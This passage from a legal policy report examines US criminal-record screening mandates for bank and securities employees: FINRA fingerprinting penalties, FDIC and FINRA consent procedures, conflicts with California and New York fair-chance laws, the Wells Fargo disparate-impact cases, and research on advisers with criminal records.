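| SG Americas Securities | $950,000 | From January 2016 | About 2,000, plus an unknown number who had left | None; unknown for those who had left |

J.P. Morgan took fingerprints from most of the people in question, but according to FINRA, it was late in fingerprinting about 2,000 of them. It checked the others' results only against the convictions that matter under banking law and a list of its own. As a result, it did not properly screen 95 percent of its unregistered associated persons for other felonies or for discipline by financial regulators. Four people with disqualifying convictions worked there during the period, one for ten years in all and another for eight. J.P. Morgan reported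 the problem itself, which FINRA considered when setting the fine.

FINRA found much the same at Citigroup. The firm fingerprinted at least 520 people only after they had started work, and could not tell whether it had fingerprinted at least 520 more on time. It checked others against the banking list alone, although securities law disqualifies people for many more offences. Both firms belong to groups that include large banks, and were probably using procedures designed for bank employees. They could get the FBI records they needed, but they were not looking for everything that securities law required.

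Of the roughly 19,000 people whom J.P. Morgan and Citigroup had not screened properly, seven were disqualified, or about one in 2,700. The true number may be higher, because a firm that fingerprints people late can no longer fingerprint those who have left.

FINRA (2024) reported that Barclays had failed to fingerprint 1,663 unregistered people in the United States on time. Of these, 1,414, or 85 percent, had left before Barclays could fingerprint them, and it cannot tell whether any of them were disqualified. The lapses ran from January 2013 to September 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *Barclays hammered with $1.25M fine over fingerprinting lapses* (2024).

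According to FINRA's order, as reported in ThinkAdvisor's *Barclays to Pay Nearly $1.3M Over Fingerprint Failures* (2024), Barclays had not, since at least January 2013, fingerprinted any of the unregistered foreign staff who needed it. Of these staff, 2,317 were still with the firm, and Barclays did not know how many others had left. Its written procedures did not require fingerprints from foreign staff, and it had no procedure for determining which employees were exempt. It had also lost the records of 534 people it had fingerprinted between 2004 and 2016.

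Barclays began to correct this before FINRA's investigation. By the time of the settlement, it had fingerprinted 1,797 of the people still with the firm, 1,646 of them abroad, according to FX News Group's *Barclays Capital to pay $1.25M fine for failing to fingerprint associated persons*. Paper cards and international post slow fingerprinting, but Barclays caught up quickly, which suggests that they were not the main obstacle.

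FINRA (2025) found that SG Americas had run background checks on about 2,000 people who worked for its affiliates but had not fingerprinted them. When the firm tried to catch up, it found that 990 people had already left. None of those it could still fingerprint was disqualified.

The law may not have required all of these fingerprints. The lawyer Glen Barrentine pointed out in *FINRA Fines Firms for Fingerprinting Failures* that employees of an affiliate do not seem to be covered by Rule 17f-2, which refers to a firm's own partners, directors, officers and employees. He had understood FINRA to apply the rule to outsiders only if they regularly handled the firm's securities, money or books, or supervised people who did. The settlement described the 2,000 only as unregistered associated persons who worked for affiliates, which suggested to him that FINRA now wanted fingerprints from all such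 people.

FINRA's published summary gives some reason to doubt that it went so far. The summary refers to associated persons "required to be fingerprinted" and says the firm was still assessing which other employees of an Indian affiliate had to be included. Both remarks imply that some people are exempt. Because SG Americas settled, no tribunal has decided in this case how far the rule extends, and other firms have to guess which of their affiliates' employees to include.

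The lapses probably affected unregistered staff because there is no outside check on whether a firm has fingerprinted them. When a firm registers a new salesperson, it files a form with FINRA. If the fingerprints do not arrive within 30 days, FINRA changes the salesperson's status to "Inactive Prints", and he or she must stop doing business. An unregistered clerk has no such status, so if the firm forgets to fingerprint the clerk, FINRA may not find out until it examines the firm or the firm reports itself, which took years at these four firms. The problem is worse at a foreign affiliate, where the people who hire staff may know little about American securities law.

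The fines were modest for firms of this size. Citigroup's came to about $120 for each person it had failed to check properly. An FBI search costs less than that, but complying also meant paying to collect fingerprints and review the results, so the fine alone gave the firm only a weak reason to comply.

Fingerprinting is also of little use if the firm is willing to work with a disqualified person. FINRA found that HB Securities, a small California brokerage, had let a disqualified individual direct its business through another man, Seung Hoon Kang. The individual steered the firm's budget, hiring, pay and capital level. FINRA fined the firm $70,000 and suspended Kang for two years.

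## How a barred person can get permission to work

A barred person can work in banking or securities if a regulator consents. In banking, the person can ask the FDIC directly. In securities, only a firm can apply, so the person must first find an employer willing to pay the fees and supervise them closely.

### Applying to the FDIC

Suppose a shop manager, aged 30, steals $8,000 from her employer in March 2023. That autumn a state court convicts her of a felony and gives her two years' probation. The theft is too large to count as a minor offence and too recent for the bar to have expired, so she needs the FDIC's consent to work at a bank.

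A barred person can apply for permission herself, or a bank or its holding company can apply for her. The FDIC expected a bank to sponsor each application until the 2022 Act ended that policy. Before then, a person without a sponsor had to ask the agency for a waiver.

The FDIC's rule in the Federal Register requires her to complete her whole sentence, including any probation and fines, before applying. She could apply from autumn 2025, and in March 2030, seven years after the theft, she will no longer need consent. For offences outside the ten-year list, an application is useful only between the end of the sentence and the date when the offence stops counting. Someone sentenced to seven years' probation and no prison time would never have a reason to apply, because the offence would stop counting before the probation ended.

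The manager sends her application to the FDIC's regional office for the state where she lives. The FDIC estimates that the paperwork takes 16 hours. According to the FDIC's *Background Investigations* (2023), a manual for its staff, the office orders an FBI fingerprint check and a separate FBI search by name. It also looks for suspicious activity reports, which banks file about possible financial crimes. Staff should not accept the application for processing until the results arrive.

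The FDIC aims to contact an applicant within 15 days of receiving her FBI record, and to send her a copy of it to check within five business days of confirming her contact details. One commenter on the rule also asked for a deadline for evaluating the application, but the FDIC did not set one.

### How the FDIC decides

The manager has to show that she is fit to work at a bank and that employing her would not threaten the bank's safety, its depositors or public confidence in it. She can't argue that she was innocent, because the FDIC does not reopen the question of guilt. However, she can explain why she took the money and what she has done since. The FDIC considers the circumstances of a crime when deciding whether to consent, even though they do not affect whether Section 19 covers the crime.

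The U.S. Code requires the FDIC to assess each applicant individually and to consider evidence of rehabilitation. The FDIC must consider the person's age at conviction, the time since then, how the offence relates to the duties of the job, work history, letters of recommendation, and certificates from job training or treatment for substance abuse. Under its own rule, the FDIC also considers the ability of the bank's managers to supervise the person, any ownership stake the person has in the bank, and the views of the bank's main regulator. Neither the statute nor the rule assigns weights to these factors, so the FDIC has a good deal of discretion.

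The manager's theft matters more for a job as a teller than for one designing the bank's website. If she applies alone, she may not have a particular job in mind, so the FDIC has no duties or supervisor to assess. A bank that sponsors her can describe both, which probably makes the risk easier to judge.

The terms of the consent also depend on who applied. If the manager applied alone, she must disclose her conviction to every bank she wants to work for. If a bank applied for her, the consent normally lets her change branches and positions within that bank, but she may need new consent for a promotion to officer or another job with greater security responsibilities. To move to a different bank, she needs a new application.

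Every approval also requires the bank's insurance against staff theft to cover the person to the same extent as others in similar jobs. An insurer can therefore keep her out of a job by refusing to cover her, even after the FDIC has approved her.

### If the FDIC refuses

An FDIC regional office can refuse a bank's application only if the agency's general counsel, or someone acting for the general counsel, certifies that the refusal is consistent with Section 19. A person who applied alone does not have this protection, but can ask the FDIC's national office to review the refusal.

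The FDIC must explain a denial in writing. The applicant then has 60 days to request a hearing or a decision on written arguments alone. At a hearing, the FDIC must first present enough evidence to support the denial, but the applicant bears the final burden of proof. The FDIC's board, or someone it appoints, decides within 60 days of receiving the certified record. Section 19 does not provide for a court appeal, although general administrative law usually allows one.

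An applicant must normally wait a year after a denial before applying again, but a sponsoring bank can shorten the wait. If the FDIC rejects the manager's own application, a bank can apply on her behalf the next day. If the FDIC rejects the bank's application too, another bank can apply immediately, or the same bank can propose a different job for her.

### Why some bank crimes need a court

For crimes on the ten-year list, such as bank fraud, only the sentencing court can make an exception during the first ten years, and only if the FDIC asks it to. The FDIC decides whether to ask by weighing the same factors as in an ordinary application.

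The former loan officer whose bank-fraud conviction became final in October 2020 would therefore have to persuade the FDIC and then a judge. The statute gives no reason for involving a judge, but Congress probably wanted a second opinion on crimes that directly threaten banks, and the sentencing court already knows the facts.

From October 2030 she can use the ordinary process, but the national office would have to review her application. A regional office cannot decide an individual's application if it involves a crime on the ten-year list.

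### How a securities firm applies

A securities firm that learns an employee is disqualified must report it to FINRA within ten days and then either end the person's employment or apply to keep them. If FINRA discovers the disqualification first, it notifies the firm, which has ten business days to apply under FINRA's *9522. Initiation of Eligibility Proceeding; Member Regulation Consideration*. If the firm misses that deadline without an extension, the employee loses their registration.

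A current employee may be able to keep working while FINRA considers the application, if the firm applies promptly and the disqualification isn't a suspension, bar or loss of licence. Since June 2021, the firm has had to supervise the employee under an interim plan while the application is pending. A new hire has to wait for approval before starting work. Banking law is stricter towards current employees. A teller convicted of a covered offence cannot keep working at the bank without the FDIC's prior consent, and cannot apply for that consent until the sentence is complete.

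The application costs $5,000, according to FINRA. The firm must describe the proposed job and, above all, how it will supervise the person. Nearly every approval requires a plan of "heightened supervision" to prevent a repeat of the earlier misconduct. For example, if a broker forged customers' signatures, the plan might require a supervisor to confirm each instruction with the customer. If the person will sell to the public, FINRA generally expects an experienced supervisor to work at the same site.

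FINRA's staff consider how serious the disqualifying event was, how long ago it happened and whether the person has committed further misconduct. They also examine the disciplinary records of the firm and the proposed supervisor. A promising applicant may fail because the only firm willing to sponsor them has a poor record.

FINRA cannot always hold the original misconduct against the applicant. Under the SEC's decision in *Van Dusen* (1981), once a sanction that the SEC or FINRA imposed for a set period has ended, FINRA can refuse re-entry only if new information reflects badly on the person. It may still consider other misconduct, the firm's record and the supervision plan. In *Ross* (1992), the SEC allowed FINRA to consider the original misconduct again if later misconduct was similar enough to form a "significant pattern". The SEC's *Proposed Rule Change To Address Brokers With a Significant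 History of Misconduct* (2020), a notice of a FINRA filing, acknowledges that such principles sometimes led FINRA to approve applications.

FINRA's staff can approve an application for a purely clerical job without a hearing. A brokerage could use this route to hire the applicant with the 2025 cocaine felony as a file clerk. Staff can also approve a previously approved person's move to a new firm if the terms of employment are essentially the same and nothing since the approval has raised new concerns.

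### Hearings, the SEC and the courts

If FINRA's staff recommend denial, the firm can request a hearing for another $2,500. Two members of FINRA's Statutory Disqualification Committee hear the case, and FINRA's enforcement lawyers argue for the staff. The firm and the disqualified person can bring a lawyer and submit evidence, and the proposed supervisor usually appears as well.

The two panel members make a recommendation to the full committee, which then makes its own recommendation to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. The council considers whether employing the person would be consistent with the public interest and the protection of investors. It issues FINRA's final decision unless the board of governors takes up the case.

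The SEC can review FINRA's decision to approve or deny the application. If FINRA approves the application, it must notify the SEC, and the approval takes effect only when the SEC acknowledges it. If FINRA denies the application, the firm has 30 days to appeal to the SEC, for itself or on the person's behalf. If the firm loses that appeal, it can take the case to a federal court of appeals.

After approval, FINRA periodically examines the firm to check that it is following its supervision plan. The firm also pays an annual fee, which is $1,500 if the person was disqualified for misconduct related to securities or commodities and $1,000 for most other felonies.

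### The employer's power

A securities firm can decide not to apply to sponsor a disqualified broker, or withdraw its application at any time before the National Adjudicatory Council rules. Without a sponsor, even a broker with strong evidence of rehabilitation cannot present it to FINRA.

This gives FINRA an employer that has agreed to watch the person and can face discipline if it fails, which the FDIC may lack when a person applies alone. But it also makes the person's chances depend on whether their work is worth the cost to a firm. A firm might pay thousands of dollars and assign a supervisor to keep a successful salesperson, but it is less likely to do so for a clerk it could easily replace.

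Banks rarely sponsor applications. The FDIC reported in the Federal Register that it received 115 applications from individuals and 16 from banks between 2021 and 2023. If it had accepted applications only from banks, most of these individuals would probably never have received a decision. A statute for AI developers would have to specify whether staff could apply without an employer's sponsorship.

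### What happens to applications

The FDIC and FINRA have published figures on the outcomes of applications, but they group them differently.

| Outcome | FDIC, five years before the 2022 Act | FDIC, December 2022 to December 2024 | FINRA, applications filed 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 276 (80%) | 1 | About 12.5% |
| Denied | 0 | 0 | Included in the row below |
| Withdrawn, returned or closed | 69 (20%) | 11 | About 73.5%, including denials |
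| Pending | Not included | None reported | About 14% |

The FDIC's figures cover only substantially complete applications. Its record of no denials is misleading, because some applicants withdrew when they expected to lose, which let them avoid a formal denial and the one-year wait that may follow. Others withdrew or had their applications returned for different reasons, such as not needing consent. The FDIC does not give a number for each reason, so nobody can calculate from its report how often it would have refused.

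After the Act, only two of the 12 applications required a judgment about the person's fitness. The FDIC approved one, and the other applicant withdrew while the regional office was preparing to recommend denial. Two cases are too few to show whether the FDIC has become stricter.

FINRA approved about one in seven of the applications that were no longer pending. The 73.5 percent figure includes applications that FINRA denied, those that firms withdrew because they expected to lose, and those that FINRA closed because the law did not require them. The SEC notice gives these figures only as percentages.

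The FDIC's applicants and FINRA's probably posed very different risks. Many of the FDIC's applicants before 2022 had old or minor offences, while FINRA's include people whom regulators have barred for misconduct in the securities industry. The gap between 80 percent and 12.5 percent therefore does not mean that FINRA would reject someone whom the FDIC would approve.

### People the figures leave out

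The approval rates do not include people who never applied. Some may not have known they could apply, or may have assumed they would be refused. Others may have feared publicity, since the FDIC has published Section 19 orders and letters on its enforcement webpage. Confusion about the law probably deterred some too. After the 2022 Act, the FDIC received multiple inquiries from people unsure whether they needed consent, and it told the vast majority they did not.

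The figures also leave out people whose prospective employers would not wait. A bank supervised by the FDIC may make a job offer conditional on a background check, but a person with a covered offence cannot start until the FDIC consents. The FDIC has no deadline for deciding, so a bank that needs a teller next month has good reason to hire someone else. There were more than 4,500 insured banks in 2024, yet banks had sponsored only about five applications a year. Some banks may have had no barred candidates they wanted to hire, so this number alone does not show how many people lost jobs because of the delay.

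In securities, every application in FINRA's figures had an employer's support. The figures exclude people whom firms dismissed or turned away to avoid applying, and these people could far outnumber the applicants.

A person who obtains the FDIC's consent on their own must still find a bank willing to hire them after learning of the conviction. The FDIC's report does not record how many of the 276 people the agency approved later worked at a bank.

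## How a screening mandate overrides fair-chance limits

While federal law bars a person from working at a bank, the bank can reject them without the waiting period and written assessment that fair-chance laws normally require. Once the FDIC consents to the person's employment, the law no longer requires the bank to reject them. If a bank in New York City still does so, it must justify the decision as most other employers would.

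A screening mandate overrides fair-chance limits through exemptions, preemption and a defence to discrimination claims. Fair-chance laws generally exempt employers, to some extent, when another law requires them to screen. If a state or city law doesn't exempt the employer, federal law preempts it where the employer cannot obey both. And if a rejected applicant sues under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, the employer can argue in its defence that it had to follow the mandate. A state or city can change its own exemption at any time, but it cannot change preemption or Title VII.

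### Exemptions in California and New York

California's Fair Chance Act, section 12952 of the Government Code, began as the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2017). It bars employers with at least five employees from asking about convictions until they have made a conditional offer, which they can still withdraw because of the background check. Before withdrawing it, they must weigh the gravity of the offence, the time that has passed and the nature of the job. They must then tell the applicant which conviction is the problem and allow five business days for a reply, or ten if the applicant is gathering evidence that the record is wrong. With narrow exceptions, they may not consider arrests that led to no conviction, nor may they consider diversion programmes or sealed convictions at all.

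None of this applies to a position for which a law requires the employer to run criminal background checks or "to restrict employment based on criminal history". For this purpose, the Act treats self-regulatory organizations' rules made under the Securities Exchange Act as federal law, so the exemption expressly covers FINRA's rules.

The exemption covers whole positions, and Section 19 restricts who may hold any job on a bank's payroll. On a plain reading, section 12952 therefore protects none of a bank's job applicants, even those whose convictions did not involve dishonesty.

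The state's regulator, the California Civil Rights Department, has favoured a narrower reading. Its *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Criminal History* (2022) would have let exempt employers ask about criminal history before an offer, but kept several limits on how they use the answer. A later draft, *Additional Modifications to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2023), adds that employers may not use conviction history in a way that has an "unjustified adverse impact" on a protected group. The Act's words, "This section does not apply", support exempting banks from the waiting periods and notices too, but they cover that section only, so the rest of California's discrimination law still applies to banks.

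New York City's Fair Chance Act sets out a hiring procedure much like California's, but it exempts actions instead of positions. According to the NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Legal Enforcement Guidance on the Fair Chance Act* (2022), the procedure does not apply to "any actions taken" under a law that requires criminal background checks or bars employment because of criminal history. A bank in the city must therefore check at each step whether federal law requires what it is about to do. The Commission, which enforces the Act, interprets exemptions narrowly and expects the employer to prove that one applies.

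The Commission also distinguishes between a duty to check and a duty to exclude. New York requires employers of home health aides to have the state health department check applicants' records. These employers may request the check before making an offer, which other employers may not do. If the department orders the employer to reject an applicant, the employer can do so at once. But if the department finds nothing disqualifying and the employer still has doubts about the record, the employer must go through the full assessment, notice and waiting period. A statute that required AI developers to run checks but named no disqualifying offences would therefore change little in New York City except the timing of the check. In California, the same statute would exempt those positions from the Fair Chance Act altogether.

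Under Article 23-A of New York State's Correction Law, which the city's law incorporates, an employer may reject an applicant over a conviction only if the offence is directly related to the job or hiring the person would create an unreasonable risk to people or property. The employer must weigh nine factors, including the applicant's age at the time of the offence, evidence of rehabilitation and the state's policy of encouraging employers to hire people with convictions.

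Article 23-A makes an exception for mandatory legal bars to employment. The city code has the same exception, which the NYC Commission quotes as covering cases where a "bar to employment is imposed by law" and no pardon or state certificate has removed it. New York grants these certificates to some people with convictions, and they can lift many state-law bars. They presumably cannot lift the Section 19 bar, since Congress gave that power to the FDIC.

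The exception does not mention FINRA or other self-regulatory organizations. This probably matters little for criminal records, because the Exchange Act itself keeps disqualified people out of securities firms unless a regulator approves.

### Which securities jobs the city exempts

New York City's procedure has a separate exemption for the rules of self-regulatory organizations, but the NYC Commission limits it to "positions regulated by" those organizations. Lawyers have disagreed about whether those positions include unregistered staff.

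*Background Checks in Banks, Conflicts with New Laws*, a 2016 article by a partner at the law firm Littler, argues that securities firms are exempt from fair-chance limits for all their employees. It reasons that statutory disqualification applies even to clerks, so a firm has to find out whether any of them has a disqualifying conviction. In 2021, the law firm HSF Kramer took a more cautious view and advised firms to follow every step of the Fair Chance Act for clerical staff, reasoning that FINRA's background-check rule does not cover them.

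The SEC's fingerprinting rule supports Littler's conclusion for many of these employees. Rule 17f-2 is a federal regulation, so a payments clerk whom the firm must fingerprint seems to fall under the city's exemption for legally required checks, whether or not FINRA regulates her position. A file clerk whom the firm may exempt from fingerprinting is a harder case, because a recent felony conviction would still disqualify him. Under the Commission's approach to mandatory bars, the firm could ask him about disqualifying convictions before making an offer, but would have to follow the city's procedure for any other convictions.

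### Hiring a teller in New York City

Suppose a bank in Manhattan advertises for a teller in October 2026. The table uses the NYC Commission's guidance to compare the bank with an ordinary private employer.

| Step | Ordinary employer | Bank | Does Section 19 change the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | May not mention criminal records or background checks | The same, unless another law expressly requires or permits it | No |
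| Application form | May not ask about criminal history | May ask about offences that Section 19 covers, but not about crime in general | Yes |
| Interviews and references | Must complete them before asking about criminal history | May ask about covered offences first | Yes |
| Criminal background check | Only after a conditional offer | May run it before an offer | Yes |
| Assessment of a covered offence | Written assessment, copy of the record and at least five business days to reply | May reject the applicant at once | Yes |
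| Assessment of any other conviction | The same written assessment, copy and waiting period | The same as for an ordinary employer | No |
| Final decision | Must consider the applicant's reply and confirm a rejection in writing | The same, except for a covered offence | Only for a covered offence |

The two tellers charged with embezzlement in the earlier example would be treated differently here. One agreed last year to repay the money through a diversion programme, and the court dismissed the charge. New York City normally forbids employers to hold a dismissed case against an applicant. But Section 19 treats the diversion agreement as a conviction, and the city makes an exception when another law bars the hire, so the bank can reject her.

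The other teller pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct. New York classes that as a violation, which is less serious than a misdemeanour, and the city does not treat violations as convictions. Section 19 does not cover the plea, so the bank may not ask him about it or reject him for it.

Banks also have to be careful with standard forms. The Commission suggests a question for employers to ask after a conditional offer, with instructions to answer "no" if the applicant withdrew a guilty plea after completing a court programme and ended up without a criminal conviction. This suits a shop or a restaurant, but a bank that copied the question could miss diversion agreements that Section 19 requires it to act on.

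If another applicant has a recent conviction for assault, the bank must follow the city's whole procedure before rejecting him. It has to state how long ago the assault happened and explain how it weighed each legal factor, not just list the factors in a form letter. It must also show that the assault is directly related to a teller's work or that hiring him would pose an unreasonable risk, and it must keep the job open while he replies.

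The procedure gives applicants a chance to correct errors in their criminal records, which are common. The Commission cites a Legal Action Center review of about 3,500 New Yorkers' criminal records from 2008 to 2011, which found errors in at least 30 percent of them. Even where a legal bar lets an employer skip the procedure, the employer must still consider evidence that the record of the disqualifying conviction is wrong. If the fraud conviction belongs to someone else with the same name, the bar never applied, and the employer must start again with the right record. The Commission recommends giving the applicant a copy of the record in these cases, although the Fair Chance Act does not require it.

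HSF Kramer suggested that financial employers wait, where the timing allowed, until after a conditional offer to ask about criminal history, even though the exemptions might let them ask earlier. A bank loses little by waiting, since a covered offence will still prevent the person from starting work. Waiting also spares the bank from having to prove that it was entitled to ask earlier.

### When an employer cannot obey both laws

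Under preemption, federal law displaces state or local law. This matters most where a local law has no exemption or one that is too narrow. Suppose a city required banks to hire any qualified applicant whose conviction was more than a year old. If an applicant had a two-year-old fraud conviction, a bank could not obey the city without violating Section 19, so the federal law would prevail.

Few fair-chance rules conflict directly with a screening mandate. Section 19 forbids a bank to employ someone with a covered offence, but it doesn't forbid the bank to interview them, make a conditional offer, send them a copy of their record or wait five days for a reply. The bank can take all these steps and then refuse to let the person start. Assessing the person's rehabilitation may be pointless when the bank cannot hire them regardless, but doing so breaks no federal law.

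HSF Kramer distinguished direct from indirect conflicts but acknowledged that the line between them was unclear. The employment lawyer Mora (2024) also wrote in *Fair Hiring in Banking* that it is "unclear" whether Section 19 fully preempts local fair-chance ordinances. A bank that ignored such an ordinance altogether would take a considerable legal risk.

According to Mora, Los Angeles County's ordinance requires financial institutions to name in their job advertisements the law that obliges them to check records or exclude people. They must also post a summary of the ordinance at work, follow the county's assessment and notice requirements, and let candidates explain their record in person, by phone or online. New York City generally forbids employers from mentioning background checks in advertisements. A bank with branches in both places therefore needs different advertisements for the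 same job, but it can obey both local laws and Section 19.

Timing can cause more trouble for securities firms. FINRA requires a firm to check the criminal disclosures on a new salesperson's registration form within 30 days of filing it. HSF Kramer thought the deadline might sometimes make it impractical to wait for a conditional offer before checking, but a court might not find a conflict if the firm could still follow both rules.

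Courts can also set aside a local rule that seriously obstructs the purpose of a federal law, even if an employer could obey both. A bank might use this argument against a very long waiting period. The argument has probably been weaker since 2022, when Congress changed Section 19 to help more people with convictions work in banking, because fair-chance laws also aim to help people with convictions find work. Congress could avoid these disputes by stating in a statute exactly which state and local rules the statute displaces.

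### The Wells Fargo cases

Preemption cannot resolve a conflict between Section 19 and Title VII, because both are federal laws. The conflict arises from claims of disparate impact, which occurs when a facially neutral policy falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not the employer intended this. The employee must identify the policy and show that it caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the policy as job-related and necessary to the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the employee can win by showing that a different practice would have served the employer's needs with less disparity.

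In *Williams v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2018), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this test to a bank that had dismissed staff because of Section 19. According to the opinion, Wells Fargo began fingerprint checks of current and prospective employees in 2010 and rescreened its entire home mortgage division in 2012. When it verified that an employee in that division had committed a covered offence, it dismissed them. The bank did not tell these employees that the FDIC could consent to their employment, and it did not offer to sponsor an application for any of them.

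Between December 2011 and March 2013, Wells Fargo dismissed at least 136 African American, 56 Latino and 28 white employees because of Section 19. Between February 2013 and November 2015, it withdrew at least 1,350 job offers to African Americans and Latinos, and 354 to others, for the same reason. The court accepted that African Americans and Latinos had lost jobs or offers at at least twice the rate of others. These figures leave out people who admitted a conviction for dishonesty when they applied, because the bank did not make them offers.

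Ten African American and Latino plaintiffs sued. On appeal, they argued that Wells Fargo should have complied with Section 19 differently, by warning people that they might need the FDIC's consent, giving them leave to apply for it, or sponsoring their applications. The bank had sometimes done these things, and the plaintiffs argued that doing them consistently would have reduced the racial disparity.

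They argued that applications were worth making, citing figures that showed the FDIC approved 99 percent of the cases it fully decided. The court replied that the FDIC usually ended weak applications without a formal denial. It put the approval rate at about 57 percent with those withdrawals included, a figure it took from the bank's brief. The FDIC's own figure of 80 percent covers a later period.

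A 57 percent chance of keeping a job is valuable to someone who would otherwise lose it, but the plaintiffs' main difficulty was that they had no evidence that FDIC consent would narrow the gap between racial groups. If all 220 dismissed employees had applied and the FDIC had approved 57 percent of each group, dismissals would have fallen from 192 to about 83 among African Americans and Latinos, and from 28 to about 12 among white employees. Many more people would have kept their jobs, but the ratio between the groups would have stayed almost the same.

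The plaintiffs had limited opportunity to gather better evidence. Wells Fargo asked for judgment before the parties had exchanged evidence on the merits, and a magistrate judge granted only part of their request for more time to collect it. The plaintiffs did not object to that ruling in the trial court, so they could not challenge it on appeal.

The Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank. It held that even if the dismissals had a disparate impact, the bank's decision to comply with Section 19 was a business necessity, given the fines it would otherwise risk. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, had urged the court to consider the wider consequences for people with convictions. The court said such arguments should be made to Congress, which narrowed Section 19 four years later.

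Sixteen days earlier, the same court had decided a related case about age. Midpage's *Charlene Eggers v. Wells Fargo* (2018) summarizes the facts. Richard Eggers joined the home mortgage division in 2005, aged 61. In 1963 he had spent two days in jail for fraud in Iowa. The bank's original name search missed the conviction, but a fingerprint check found it in 2010. Wells Fargo offered him leave to seek the FDIC's consent, and dismissed him when he refused. He later obtained consent but declined to return.

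Eggers sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over, and his widow continued the case after his death. She argued that the bank harmed older workers by refusing to sponsor applications and by failing to tell staff about the FDIC's consent before rescreening them. The argument has some logic, since older people have had more time to acquire a conviction and the bar did not then expire. But the court ruled against her because she offered no statistics. Under the 2022 Act, a conviction like his would have stopped disqualifying him decades before he applied.

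The Eighth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in seven states, from Arkansas to North Dakota. Courts in California and New York may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them. The reasoning also depends on a federal mandate. The law firm Ogletree contrasts Eggers's case with cases where courts struck down sweeping exclusions that employers had adopted voluntarily and without a business justification.

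### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Federal agencies have since retreated from disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which declared this form of liability unconstitutional and told agencies to give such cases low priority. According to the lawyers Quackenboss and Paschal, those agencies included the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's traditional guidance on analysing these claims was also unconstitutional.

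Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, because an executive order cannot repeal a provision that Congress wrote into Title VII. The Supreme Court could strike down the provision, however, and Quackenboss and Paschal expect the government's arguments to reach the Court eventually. Rejected applicants can no longer rely on the EEOC to investigate for free before they decide whether to pay for a lawsuit. Many of their lawyers now add a claim of intentional discrimination, which could survive if the disparate-impact claim fails.

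States and cities, meanwhile, have been restricting how employers use criminal history. *Fair Hiring in Focus* (Devata and Mora, 2026) describes a Washington State law, in effect since 1 July 2026, that forbids automatic exclusions based on criminal history and requires employers to document an individual assessment before rejecting someone. Philadelphia has shortened the period for which employers may consider misdemeanours from seven years to four. California's regulator has stepped up its investigations, in which it demands job advertisements, offer letters and notices. Even minor technical errors can lead to a settlement. In May 2026 California legislators were also considering a bill to make criminal history a protected characteristic, like race or disability.

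Banks now face less risk from federal disparate-impact investigations than Wells Fargo did in 2018, but more from state and city regulators. The exemptions in fair-chance laws therefore probably matter more to banks now than the Title VII defence.

### Rejections the mandate does not require

A bank that screens more strictly than Section 19 requires does so at its own legal risk. Mora warned that a bank has "no safe harbor from other laws" if it rejects someone for an offence that Section 19 doesn't cover. This applies to a blanket rule against hiring anyone with a felony conviction, and to a private list of disqualifying offences that goes beyond the statute. In New York City, an outside screening firm can also be liable if it helps an employer apply such a list without considering applicants individually.

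Because of the Fair Hiring in Banking Act of 2022, federal law no longer requires banks to reject many applicants it once barred. Suppose an applicant stole $5,000 from her employer in June 2015, and a state court convicted her of a felony and gave her probation. Until December 2022, a bank had to reject her unless the FDIC consented. Section 19 no longer applies to her because more than seven years have passed since the theft. The bank may still reject her, but it can no longer give federal law as the reason.

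In New York City, the bank now has to assess her under Article 23-A. It could point to an obvious connection between theft and a teller's job. But it would also have to consider the eleven years since the theft and her work record in that time, and show that they had not removed the concern. If it used its old procedure and rejected her as soon as it saw the conviction, it would break city law.

California's exemption might still cover the bank, because federal law still restricts employment as a teller based on criminal history. The state regulator's narrower reading would reduce that protection. California's ban on unjustified adverse impact would apply either way.

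The bank would also have a weaker defence under Title VII. The Eighth Circuit relied on the fines that Wells Fargo faced if it kept employing people with covered offences, and no bank can face such a fine for hiring this applicant. The court added that any bank would sensibly prefer its customers to deal with people who had no convictions for dishonesty. A bank could try to rely on that remark, but it would have to show why an eleven-year-old theft still mattered for the job.

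A bank that miscalculates when an offence expires now risks either employing someone whom Section 19 bars or rejecting an applicant without the procedure that local law requires. The penalties for knowingly breaking Section 19 are much heavier than those for breaking local law, so a cautious bank will be tempted to treat doubtful cases as barred. However, New York City's law does not exempt a bank that mistakenly believes the bar applies.

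Securities firms have not had to make this adjustment, because the ten-year felony rule still applies to them. After the FDIC revised its rules, the law firm Epstein Becker Green expected advocates to press FINRA for similar changes, but FINRA could not shorten the felony rule on its own, because it is part of the Exchange Act. A brokerage in Manhattan can therefore reject the applicant with the 2025 cocaine felony by telling her that federal law disqualifies her, while a bank in the same building would have to give her its written assessment and at least five business days to reply.

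## Whether criminal-record screening prevents misconduct

Screening mandates rest on the assumption that people with certain records are more likely to steal from a financial firm or cheat its customers. Financial advisers with criminal records do receive more complaints than their colleagues. But advisers with records are a small part of the workforce, so barring them may prevent little misconduct, and most of those barred would have done no harm.

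### Financial advisers with criminal records

*Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection* (Law and Mills, 2019) compared advisers who already had a criminal record when they entered the profession with advisers who did not. It used these early records because an employer can find them before hiring. The advisers with records were more likely to draw customer complaints, and those complaints were more likely to end in a payment. Mutual funds run by the firms that employed them had neither better returns nor lower fees, so customers do not seem to have gained anything in exchange for the extra risk.

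*Do Financial Gatekeepers Under-Protect Investors?*, Law's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that 2.3 percent of advisers had a criminal record. Advisers with records were 32 percent more likely than others to draw complaints. Their complaints were 28 percent more likely to end in an award or settlement, and 63 percent more likely to involve a settlement above $100,000.

Most advisers with a record draw no complaints, even though their risk is 32 percent higher. If 10 in every 100 advisers without a record draw a complaint, about 13 in every 100 with a record will. Only 2.3 percent of advisers have a record, so replacing all of them with people who have none would reduce the number of advisers who draw complaints by less than 1 percent (2.3 percent multiplied by 32 percent). Settlement costs could fall by more, since complaints against advisers with records more often lead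 to large settlements.

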